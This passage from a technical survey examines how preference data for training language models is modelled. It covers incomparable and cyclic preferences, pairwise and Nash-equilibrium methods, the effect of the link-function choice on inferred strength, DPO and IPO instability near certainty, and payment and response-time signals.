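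Vector rewards score each objective separately without fixing how much of one is worth how much of another, but they often leave too much undecided. Wang points out that if the objectives include enjoying a piece of cake, neither eating the cake nor preventing the Holocaust is better on every objective. A method that discards an option only when another is better on every objective therefore keeps both. Such a method also treats equally good options and incomparable options alike.

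Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, try to learn the difference from annotators, who can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. If $\delta_i$ is the first option's advantage on value $i$ and $\bar\delta$ is the average advantage, the four answers have the scores

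$$h_{\succ} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\prec} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\approx} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\parallel} = \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta,$$

and the probability of each answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The score for "incomparable" grows as the values pull further apart. With two values and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the model predicts:

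| Advantages of the first option | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 91% | under 1% | 7% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 25% | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| (6, −6) | 3% | 3% | 6% | 88% |
| (10, −1) | 82% | under 1% | 2% | 16% |

The model separates equality from conflict and, at this setting of $\gamma$, still classifies a lopsided trade-off as a clear preference. It also passes the small-improvement test, because raising 6 to 6.2 in the third row leaves "incomparable" at 88%.

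Using several values makes the model harder to learn. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss when there are two or more values, so training can settle on a solution that is not the best. The engineer must also fix the number of values in advance. With two values, unlimited comparisons would recover both, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of values fit the same comparisons equally well. The comparisons determine only the sum of the values, so nobody could tell from the fitted model how kind or how honest an answer is.

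Annotators may also choose "incomparable" because a prompt is unclear or information is missing. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this but model only conflicts between values, so the designer has to write instructions that distinguish these conflicts from unclear prompts and missing information.

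## Preference cycles and models that score pairs

Some annotators have a clear preference in every pair they see, rather than calling any two answers incomparable, but no ranking fits all their choices. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, they would rather have had one of the other options whichever one they take. A model that gives each option a single score cannot represent such a cycle.

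### Cycles within one person

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that a systematic way of choosing can lead to a cycle of preferences. He offered students gambles that ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning \$4.00. Several students chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, because the chances of winning were almost the same. They chose the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last, because the difference was obvious.

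One participant in the kidney interviews reasoned similarly, dismissing a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Suppose someone chooses the patient who has waited longer if the waiting times differ by more than two years, and otherwise chooses the patient who would gain more life.

| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 9 |

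This person chooses A over B and B over C because of life expectancy, but C over A because C has waited four years longer.

Tversky's results are weaker evidence than the example suggests. He picked his eight main participants from a larger group because their choices in a first session suggested cycles, and even they did not always give the same answer when he repeated a choice. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most data of this kind could come from people whose ranking is consistent at any one moment but changes over time.

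That explanation has a testable limit. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so if every choice follows some ranking,

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \leq 2.$$

If all three probabilities were 0.7, they would add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings could produce, whether the rankings came from one person or a crowd. At 2/3 each, the total is exactly 2.

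### Three consistent people without a common ranking

Three people with consistent preferences can reach that limit. Suppose one ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785.

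Suppose a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to many comparisons from this group. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had. Each option wins 2/3 of the comparisons in one pairing and 1/3 in the other, so all three have the same total and get the same score. The model therefore predicts 1/2 for every pair, just as it would if all three people were indifferent. A larger network would not help. The problem is also hard to notice from the training loss, which averages 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model with the true probabilities.

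The tie also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If half are between A and B, a quarter between B and C, and a quarter between C and A, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A scores highest only because annotators more often saw it next to B, the option it beats. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a fitted reward depends in this way on the policy that supplied the answers. A model that takes both answers as input together would, with unlimited data, learn the true probability for every pair in its training data.

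### Giving each answer a direction

The simplest such model is a network that takes in two answers and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. It is slow, because comparing 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions instead of 100 scores, and its prediction can change if the answers swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model. A language model reads one answer at a time and outputs a vector instead of a score. In the two-dimensional case, answer $i$ has the vector $(a_i, b_i)$, and

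$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(s(i \succ j)\big).$$

This product is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the answers reverses its sign. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1. If every $b$ equals 1, the product is $a_i - a_j$, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

To see how the model represents a cycle, let all the vectors have length $\ell$ and let $\theta_i$ be the direction of answer $i$. The product becomes

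$$s(i \succ j) = \ell^2 \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i),$$

so each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If $\ell^2 = 0.80$, all three log odds are $\ln 2$ and all three probabilities are 2/3, as in the group of three people. The coordinates are not separate values such as honesty and kindness, where more is better. Only the angle between two answers matters, and a circle has no top.

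The full model adds up the products from several such planes, and part of the network sets each plane's weight based on the prompt. With enough planes, the model can reproduce any table of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on cycles they built from AI ratings of answers by switching criteria between comparisons. For example, they counted A as better than B for its honesty, B as better than C for its helpfulness, and C as better than A for its honesty. Their model predicted these comparisons with 100% accuracy, against 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. The test confirms that the model can learn cycles, but no person had expressed these preferences.

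On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Each RewardBench question has one better answer and one worse answer, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every question right. The gains must therefore come from something other than cycles in the test, perhaps from easier training.

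Zhang and colleagues also used the models to train policies. After three rounds, a GPT-4 judge preferred the policies trained with the General Preference Model more often, but their answers were longer. In one comparison, the win rate against a reference model rose from 44.2% to 48.3%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 42.2% to 37.7%. The corrected rate fell in all four comparisons that used this judge.

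### A game between two policies

A model that scores pairs leaves the developer without a single number to maximise. Munos and colleagues define the goal as a game instead. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's answer. The best policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

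An opponent can always copy the policy, so no policy can guarantee a payoff above 1/2. The equilibrium policy guarantees exactly 1/2, which means that people would not prefer any other policy to it more than half the time. (Later work also derives a worst-case guarantee for people's average welfare.)

In the three-way cycle, a policy that always answers A fails this test, because people prefer C to A two times in three. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time passes it. Against an opponent that always answers A, its payoff is $\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and it is also $\tfrac{1}{2}$ against an opponent that always answers B or always answers C.

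Munos and colleagues argue that this mixture reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a reward model does. If the group that prefers A to B shrinks slightly, B gets the highest reward, and a policy that maximises reward always answers B. If the group grows slightly, the policy switches to A, whereas the equilibrium changes only gradually. But the switch is sudden only when there is no penalty for leaving the starting model. If the group's share falls from 33% to 29%, the policy under the penalised objective, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral starting model, answers B about 47% of the time, C 32% and A 21%. The equilibrium does not always preserve diversity either. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that answer.

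The two goals can also differ when there are no cycles. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is correct. One policy always gives an answer with score 2, and another gives an answer with score 10 in 30% of cases and score 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score, 3 against 2, but people prefer the first policy's answer about 62% of the time. A policy free to choose any answer would always give the one with score 10, so the difference matters only when something limits the choice of policy, such as the penalty or the model's abilities.

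In training, the current policy generates one answer and an opponent generates another, and the preference model's probability serves as the reward. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent, and prove that a simplified version of the method converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In their summarising experiment, the language model PaLM 2 preferred the best version's summaries to those from ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. When the opponent was the starting model alone, the win rate was 14.8%. The researchers had not tuned the methods carefully and say the experiment was not meant to show that either is superior.

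Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the goal is pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. A deployed assistant has no such opponent, except perhaps a rival product designed to win comparisons against it.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most prompts probably have some answers that nearly everyone rejects, even when preferences among the good answers form cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that the General Preference Model has difficulty representing a cycle together with an answer that beats or loses to all its members. In a single plane, an answer beats only those within the next half-turn. The members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no answer can beat them all. Adding a second plane solves the problem, because one plane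 can represent the cycle and the other the overall winner.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of planes, some cycles cannot have a winner above them. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it holds the cycle's vectors fixed. Rearranging the vectors, as they do in the two-plane case, allows a winner above the cycle they use as a counterexample.

Their hybrid model gives each answer both a score and a vector:

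$$s(i \succ j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{v_i^\top W v_j}_{\text{cycle}},$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. Any table of log odds splits into two such parts. An answer's score is its average log odds against all the answers, including 0 against itself, and the cyclic part is whatever remains.

Suppose that, in log odds, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 0.5. The averages are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the predicted gaps are 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. Subtracting these from the original margins leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5. The original preferences contain no cycle, since A beats both the others and B beats C. A "cyclic part" therefore shows only that the log odds do not add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

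Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to find the one good answer among four.

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, one plane | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, two planes | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid, one plane | 57.6% | 71.0% |
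| Hybrid, two planes | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The General Preference Model's earlier advantage has almost disappeared. The hybrid scores about one point higher than the best alternative, but removing one of its design details changed its accuracy by between -1.1 and +0.6 points. The theory also requires the vectors to average to zero, and in one trained model they didn't, so they had probably absorbed some of the ranking. The sizes of the two parts therefore don't show how cyclic the training preferences were.

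Koriyama and Liang measure how far preferences depart from a ranking by the largest error that remains after fitting the best single scores to the log odds. This error is 0.5 in the last example and 0.69 in the group of three people. Nash learning gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF when the error is zero. The two policies stay close when it is small, and most of the correction happens by the second round of training. Whether scoring pairs is worthwhile therefore depends on how large the error is in human preferences.

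### What human data can show

The usual ways of collecting human preferences make cycles hard to see. The annotators for InstructGPT ranked whole lists of answers, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two answers to a prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In the votes data, one comment counts as better than another if it appeared later but has a higher score. If A is better than B by this rule, and B is better than C, then A is also later and higher-scoring than C, so these comparisons cannot form a cycle, whatever the voters think. Jahan and colleagues looked for cycles only in the judgments of language models.

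The closest human evidence on moral choices comes from Chawla and colleagues, who fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to Moral Machine decisions about 50 types of character. The fitted mixture has three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, often over children. The third has 15%. The weights are shares of comparisons rather than of people, so the second ranking could describe a quarter of visitors or many visitors some of the time.

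This disagreement need not produce cycles. If the choices attributed to the largest ranking always followed it, they would form a majority in every pair, so the majorities would match that ranking and could not form a cycle. Cycles remain possible only because people do not always follow their rankings. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that people disagree than that their combined preferences form cycles.

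### Cycles in language models

Developers increasingly use language models in place of annotators, and these judges also produce cycles. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of the sets of three answers judged by GPT-4o, 12.2% of those judged by Llama 4 and 15.3% of those judged by Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter version. A judge that chose at random in every pair would produce cycles in 25% of sets. Some of the observed cycles may come from nearly random choices between answers of similar quality.

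In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues published a more careful test of seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair of 50 items many times, with four wordings and in both orders. They chose the funnier joke, the Moral Machine character a car should sacrifice, the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on triples that every Bradley-Terry model meets. They then calculated the shortfall they would expect if the probability of each choice were some increasing function of the difference between the two items' overall scores.

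The actual shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task, and it persisted when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones for different answers. Their mixture model usually predicted new pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. But correlated noise could produce the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two explanations. The number of rankings is also uncertain. On the Moral Machine, the mixture used almost all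 of its five allowed rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and in simulations the method became less reliable at five. It needed only one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, which resembled the largest human ranking.

The factual tasks show why a cycle alone is not a sign of plural values. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the separate "views" in DeepSeek-R1's fitted rankings are just inconsistent mistakes. Denver was third in some of these rankings and forty-first in another, and comparisons involving Denver broke strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as average.

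### When the choice depends on what is available

The standard objection to cyclic preferences, as to incomplete ones, is that others could exploit them. Someone with cyclic preferences might pay a little for each swap and end up back with their original option and less money. On this view, a cycle is a mistake, and a developer helps people by removing it.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that choices can reasonably depend on the menu, the set of options available. For example, a polite guest takes an apple if the bowl holds two, but leaves the last one for somebody else. The guest prefers an apple to nothing in the first case and nothing to an apple in the second. If we describe taking the apple in the second case as "taking the last apple", the apparent inconsistency disappears and an ordinary score for each option can represent both choices.

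Without a limit, this defence would excuse any pattern of choices, since any two menus differ in some way. A reasonable limit is to count options as different only when the person can give a reason that refers to the difference. The guest can easily give one. The person choosing between kidney patients might say that a four-year gap is unfair and a two-year gap is not, but would still have to explain why two gaps that don't matter add up to one that decides the choice. Seeing all three patients together might persuade that person to change the rule. There is no such reason when a language model puts Denver in two different places. Nobody in Condorcet's group has made a mistake, and the remaining question is which procedure would be fair to all three people.

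Models that score pairs capture only a small part of menu dependence. An answer's score can depend on the answer it is compared with, but not on a third option, so none of these models could represent the guest from comparisons of "apple" with "nothing" alone. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced the third option shown to Llama 3 judges, the judges reversed their preference between the other two answers in 7% to 17% of cases. Reversals were more common when the replaced option came first in the list, which suggests that position explains part of the effect. The researchers did not report how often the judges reversed their preference when the menu stayed the same.

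The appropriate response to a cycle depends on its cause. Bradley-Terry gives the answers in a balanced cycle equal scores, so the starting model's existing tendencies determine which one it produces. Nash learning chooses among them at random. Random choice may be fair to three people with conflicting rankings, but on a question about city populations it would regularly produce wrong answers. Repeating comparisons would help identify random error, and recording who made each choice would distinguish disagreement between annotators from cycles within one annotator's choices. When one annotator's choices form a cycle, that person could look at all three options at once and say whether the earlier choices still stand.

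## Inferring strength of preference from how often people choose

Training often improves some answers at the expense of others, so a developer needs to know how much better one answer is than another, even if people's choices contain no cycles. The link function converts how often people choose one answer over another into an estimate of this difference. Inferring that A is much better than B because people choose A 99% of the time therefore requires an assumption, which varies with the link function.

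### Four small improvements or one large one

Suppose a developer can make one of two changes to a system. One improves the answers to four questions, and people prefer each new answer to the old one 75% of the time. The other improves the answer to one question, and people prefer the new answer 99% of the time. All five questions are equally common. The developer inverts the link function to turn each percentage into a utility gap, then adds up the gaps for each change.

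| Link function | Gap at 75% | Four such gaps | Gap at 99% | Better change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 4.39 | 4.60 | The single improvement |
| Gaussian | 0.67 | 2.70 | 2.33 | The four improvements |

The decision reverses between the two rows, even though the data are the same, because the logistic link treats a 99% preference as about 4.2 times as strong as a 75% preference, while the Gaussian link treats it as about 3.4 times as strong. The two links usually fit data about equally well, so the fit seldom shows which row to trust.

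Both links also assume that equal choice frequencies mean equal gaps in utility. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two corrections. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Even if it fits these choices perfectly, a Bradley-Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important.

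In random utility theory, how often people choose the better answer depends on the gap in utility between the answers relative to the noise in people's judgment. A spelling mistake is trivial but easy to see, so there is little noise, and nearly everyone chooses the better answer even though the gap is small. Choice frequencies can therefore make a minor error appear to matter more than a serious one. If a dangerous drug dose is hard to spot and only 60% of annotators choose the safer answer, the gap inferred under a logistic model is 0.41, less than a tenth of the gap for a typo that 99% of them reject.

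### Small changes near certainty

Under the logistic link, a rise in choice frequency from 50% to 75% implies the same gain in utility as a rise from 99% to about 99.7%. Small errors in frequencies near 0% or 100% therefore become large errors in utility, which spread to other comparisons. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) analyses how far they spread.

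Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. Multiplying the odds, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, gives a prediction that people choose A over B 67% of the time. If training shifts the first figure from 99% to 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. If training shifts it to 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper gives about 96% for the last case, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

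Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing link has this problem when preferences are nearly certain. With a Gaussian link, for example, the same two shifts give predictions of 50% and 95%. However, large effects occur only in a small range of cases. If every combination of the two known probabilities were equally likely, then by their formula the Bradley-Terry model would magnify a small change in the first more than twofold in about 7% of cases and more than tenfold in about 0.3%.

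They also study the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. This model is also sensitive near certainty, but over a smaller range, and they suggest that collecting longer rankings could make training more robust. The range is smaller partly because they measure the probability of a complete ranking. Any one complete ranking of several options is fairly unlikely, so its probability has less room to change. For any single pair, the same scores give the same probabilities in both models.

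To look for the effect in a trained system, the researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. Each dataset favoured one animal over a second 99% of the time. The share favouring the second over the third varied from 0% to 100%, and no dataset compared the first directly with the third. The trained models' preference between the first and third moved from near 0 to near 1 with fairly small changes in the data. Some of these jumps happened outside the theoretical range, so something else, such as the model's existing biases, probably contributed.

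Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this instability or weaken the strongest preferences. They suggest accepting it in systems that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, and weakening strong preferences in general-purpose systems. But a general-purpose system also has to avoid grave harms, and people's preferences about those may be among the strongest in the data.

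### When DPO ignores its penalty

Small samples make the problem worse. If people prefer an answer 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of winning 100 comparisons out of 100, and the best-fitting utility gap is then infinite. Language-model datasets usually have only one comparison per pair, which makes the observed frequency either 0% or 100%.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how an infinite gap in inferred reward affects DPO. The penalty for leaving the starting model is meant to keep some probability on the losing answer, but an infinite gap outweighs any finite penalty. The best policy therefore never gives the losing answer, however large the penalty's weight $\beta$ is. The researchers suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps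 its scores finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection, although stopping training early can help.

They place both methods in a more general family, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, setting $\Psi$ to the log odds gives RLHF and DPO. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), leaves the probability as it is, so $\Psi$ can't exceed 1. If $s(y)$ is the DPO score defined earlier, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and under the starting model, the loss for one comparison is

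$$\left(\frac{s(y_w) - s(y_l)}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose one of two answers always wins and the starting model gives them equally often. DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between the answers' log-probabilities, so at its optimum the model always gives the winner. IPO aims for a fixed gap of $1/(2\beta)$, so at its optimum the model gives the winner 62% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$.

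The researchers tested this only on problems with three or four options. In one, option 4 beat each of the others 75% of the time. Option 1 beat option 2 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO picked option 1 and IPO picked option 4. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% result, but that can't be the whole explanation. If every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by total wins, so DPO trained to its optimum would also pick option 4.

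IPO instead assumes that the strength of a preference is proportional to how far its frequency exceeds 50%. In the opening example, the four improvements are worth $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and the single one is worth 0.49. Even a unanimous preference is worth only 0.5, so correcting dangerous medical advice can never count for more than two improvements in style that people prefer 75% of the time. This assumption is reasonable if the developer wants to win as many comparisons as possible, but not if some comparisons matter far more than others.

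### Learning the link from data

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does not choose a link in advance. The method keeps one score per answer but lets the link be any increasing curve:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \Psi\big(h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_0)\big), \qquad h(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\Psi$ is the unknown link. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number, the difference in $h$. As in DPO, the score comes from the policy. The link $\Psi$ absorbs the factor $\beta$.

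A developer can learn the scores and the curve together because the gaps between answers to the same prompt have to add up. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, each 75% of the time. If one curve applies throughout, these four gaps are equal, and the gap between A and E is four times as large as each of them. The developer can then check how often people prefer A to E. The logistic link predicts 98.8% and the Gaussian link 99.7%. If the true figure is above 99%, the four improvements in the opening example are worth more than the single one.

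It would take hundreds of repeated comparisons of A and E to tell these two predictions apart. Kallus instead combines comparisons of many different pairs, and shows that if the gaps vary enough, the comparisons determine the scores up to a constant for each prompt and a common scale. The scale remains unknown because doubling every gap and stretching the curve to match leaves every probability unchanged. The developer therefore fixes the scale by limiting how far the policy may move from the starting model.

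The paper develops three ways to train a policy on this basis.

| Method | What it does about the unknown curve | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy | Approaches the best policy as data grow, at no known rate |
| OSPO | Estimates the curve by smoothing the recorded choices | Known rate, with little effect from small errors in the curve |
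| RSPO | Avoids the curve by requiring larger score differences when an answer wins than when it loses | Known rate, sometimes much slower |

For one fairly complex class of policies, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO. All three guarantees require that the class of policies includes the best one, that scores are bounded, and that the comparisons cover the answers the starting model gives. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum, while the practical versions take approximate gradient steps.

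Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices that departed further and further from the logistic curve, with small utility gaps producing nearly random choices and large gaps producing consistent ones. In a small artificial problem with 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the curve was logistic. DPO got worse as the curve changed, while OSPO performed best throughout. A second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with another model's scores standing in for human utilities. DPO again got worse, but OSPO and PSPO were noisy, and the practical version of RSPO was the most stable of the new methods. Each method was run only four times, so this test gives a rough indication at best.

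The method still applies the same curve to every question, so if people reject a typo and a dangerous dose equally often, both corrections get the same gap, whatever the curve's shape. Kallus also discusses a looser model in which noise can vary between questions, as long as people choose the better answer more than half the time. In that model, choices show which answer is better, but for flexible policies they generally can't show by how much.

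### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from ordinal comparisons, which record only which of two answers to a prompt is better. Suppose model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 writes the better poem. One developer cares more about medicine and another cares more about poetry, but they agree on which medical answer and which poem are better. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers need a different kind of data.

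The proof assumes that the developer's preferences contain no noise, so it doesn't by itself rule out learning strength from frequencies. The arguments against using frequencies are the typo example and the lack of repeated comparisons in real datasets. The result also doesn't show that developers need numbers. The missing information is how improvements on different prompts compare, and an ordinal question can supply it. For example, knowing whether the medical or the poetic correction matters more would settle the choice between the two models.

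The researchers still collected more than 25,000 numerical judgments of how much annotators would pay to replace one answer with a better one, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. These judgments reportedly took 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. One annotator put a high value on replacing "#NAME?" with a real answer to a question about data structures, and another put a low value on replacing an explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal one.

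Their training method, CDPO, replaces the logistic loss with

$$\big(s(y') - s(y) - w\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the DPO score and $w$ is the amount someone would pay to move from $y$ to $y'$. If every preferred answer had the same value, $w = 1/2$, this would be the IPO loss multiplied by a constant. IPO in effect assigns the same price to every recorded choice, and CDPO asks the annotator for the price.

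In the most direct test, annotators judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. When the researchers trained a language model on the payment data, CDPO picked the preferred answer about as often as DPO (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when they weighted each case by the payment (56.7% against 52.8%). It did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style. On Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult prompts, CDPO's win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9% and DPO's was 3.8%, but both rates are too low for this result to add much evidence.

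The researchers also found that the distribution of payments was more peaked than a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This doesn't follow, because the model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judging a given pair, not for the gaps across all the pairs in a dataset.

The main objection to using payments is that they depend on wealth. CDPO's guarantee assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same however much money a person has. In practice, a rich annotator might offer \$50 to fix a typo and a poor one \$5 to fix a dangerous dose. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of a constant difference in wealth but also any real difference in how much people care. Whether that is fair depends on how one compares strength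 of preference across people.

Rescaling doesn't help when someone's budget runs out. A person who can spend at most \$100 may offer \$100 to prevent a serious injury and \$100 to prevent a death, so payments, like frequencies, fail to distinguish between grave harms. The payments in this study were hypothetical, so people were less constrained by their budgets but also had less reason to answer carefully. A payment also measures what the annotator would give up, even though the harm from dangerous advice falls on the user who follows it.

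Quality grades can show strength of preference without using money. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each of several ratings instead of a single score. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie the ratings to absolute quality. An answer with a typo might still be "good", while one that gives a dangerous dose would be "bad". Training with these labels raised average accuracy on three tests by 0.3 to 1.0 points but lowered it on a fourth. However, three labels can't separate bad answers from catastrophic ones, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that the steps on a rating scale need not be equally large.

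### How long people take to choose

People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, and a website can record the time at almost no cost. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold $a$ in favour of one option. If the utility gap is $d$, then

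$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ad)}{d},$$

where $T$ is the decision time. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the times carry further information. With $a = 1$, the formulas give:

| How often people choose A | Utility gap | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 2.30 | 0.43 |
| 99.99% | 4.61 | 0.22 |

Telling a 99% choice rate from a 99.99% one with reasonable confidence takes about 300 repeated choices, but the average decision time is half as long at the higher rate. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when utility is a weighted sum of features, the error in estimates based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, but only polynomially when decision times are included. Their loss function also reduces the effect of errors in estimating average times. In their experiments,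 including one with generated images, they simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the results don't show whether real annotators behave this way. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also relies on the drift-diffusion model to prove that decision times can help a reward model adapt to new kinds of people when choices alone can't.

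A fast decision may only mean that the difference was easy to see. Annotators can spot a typo at a glance but may need a minute to check a drug dose. With $a = 1$, the utility gap equals the average choice, scored +1 for A and −1 for B, divided by the average time. If people choose correctly 99% of the time in both cases but take ten times as long over the dose, this formula gives the dose a tenth of the typo's importance. Sawarni and colleagues allow for time spent reading, but this doesn't cover the time spent checking a dose, which is part of the decision.

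Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. Their method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger utility gaps to the faster ones. It uses only the order within each annotator's comparisons, so differences in speed between annotators don't matter. They note that, under reasonable assumptions, a correct ranking of utility gaps determines the utilities up to a scale and a zero point. In simulations, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data.

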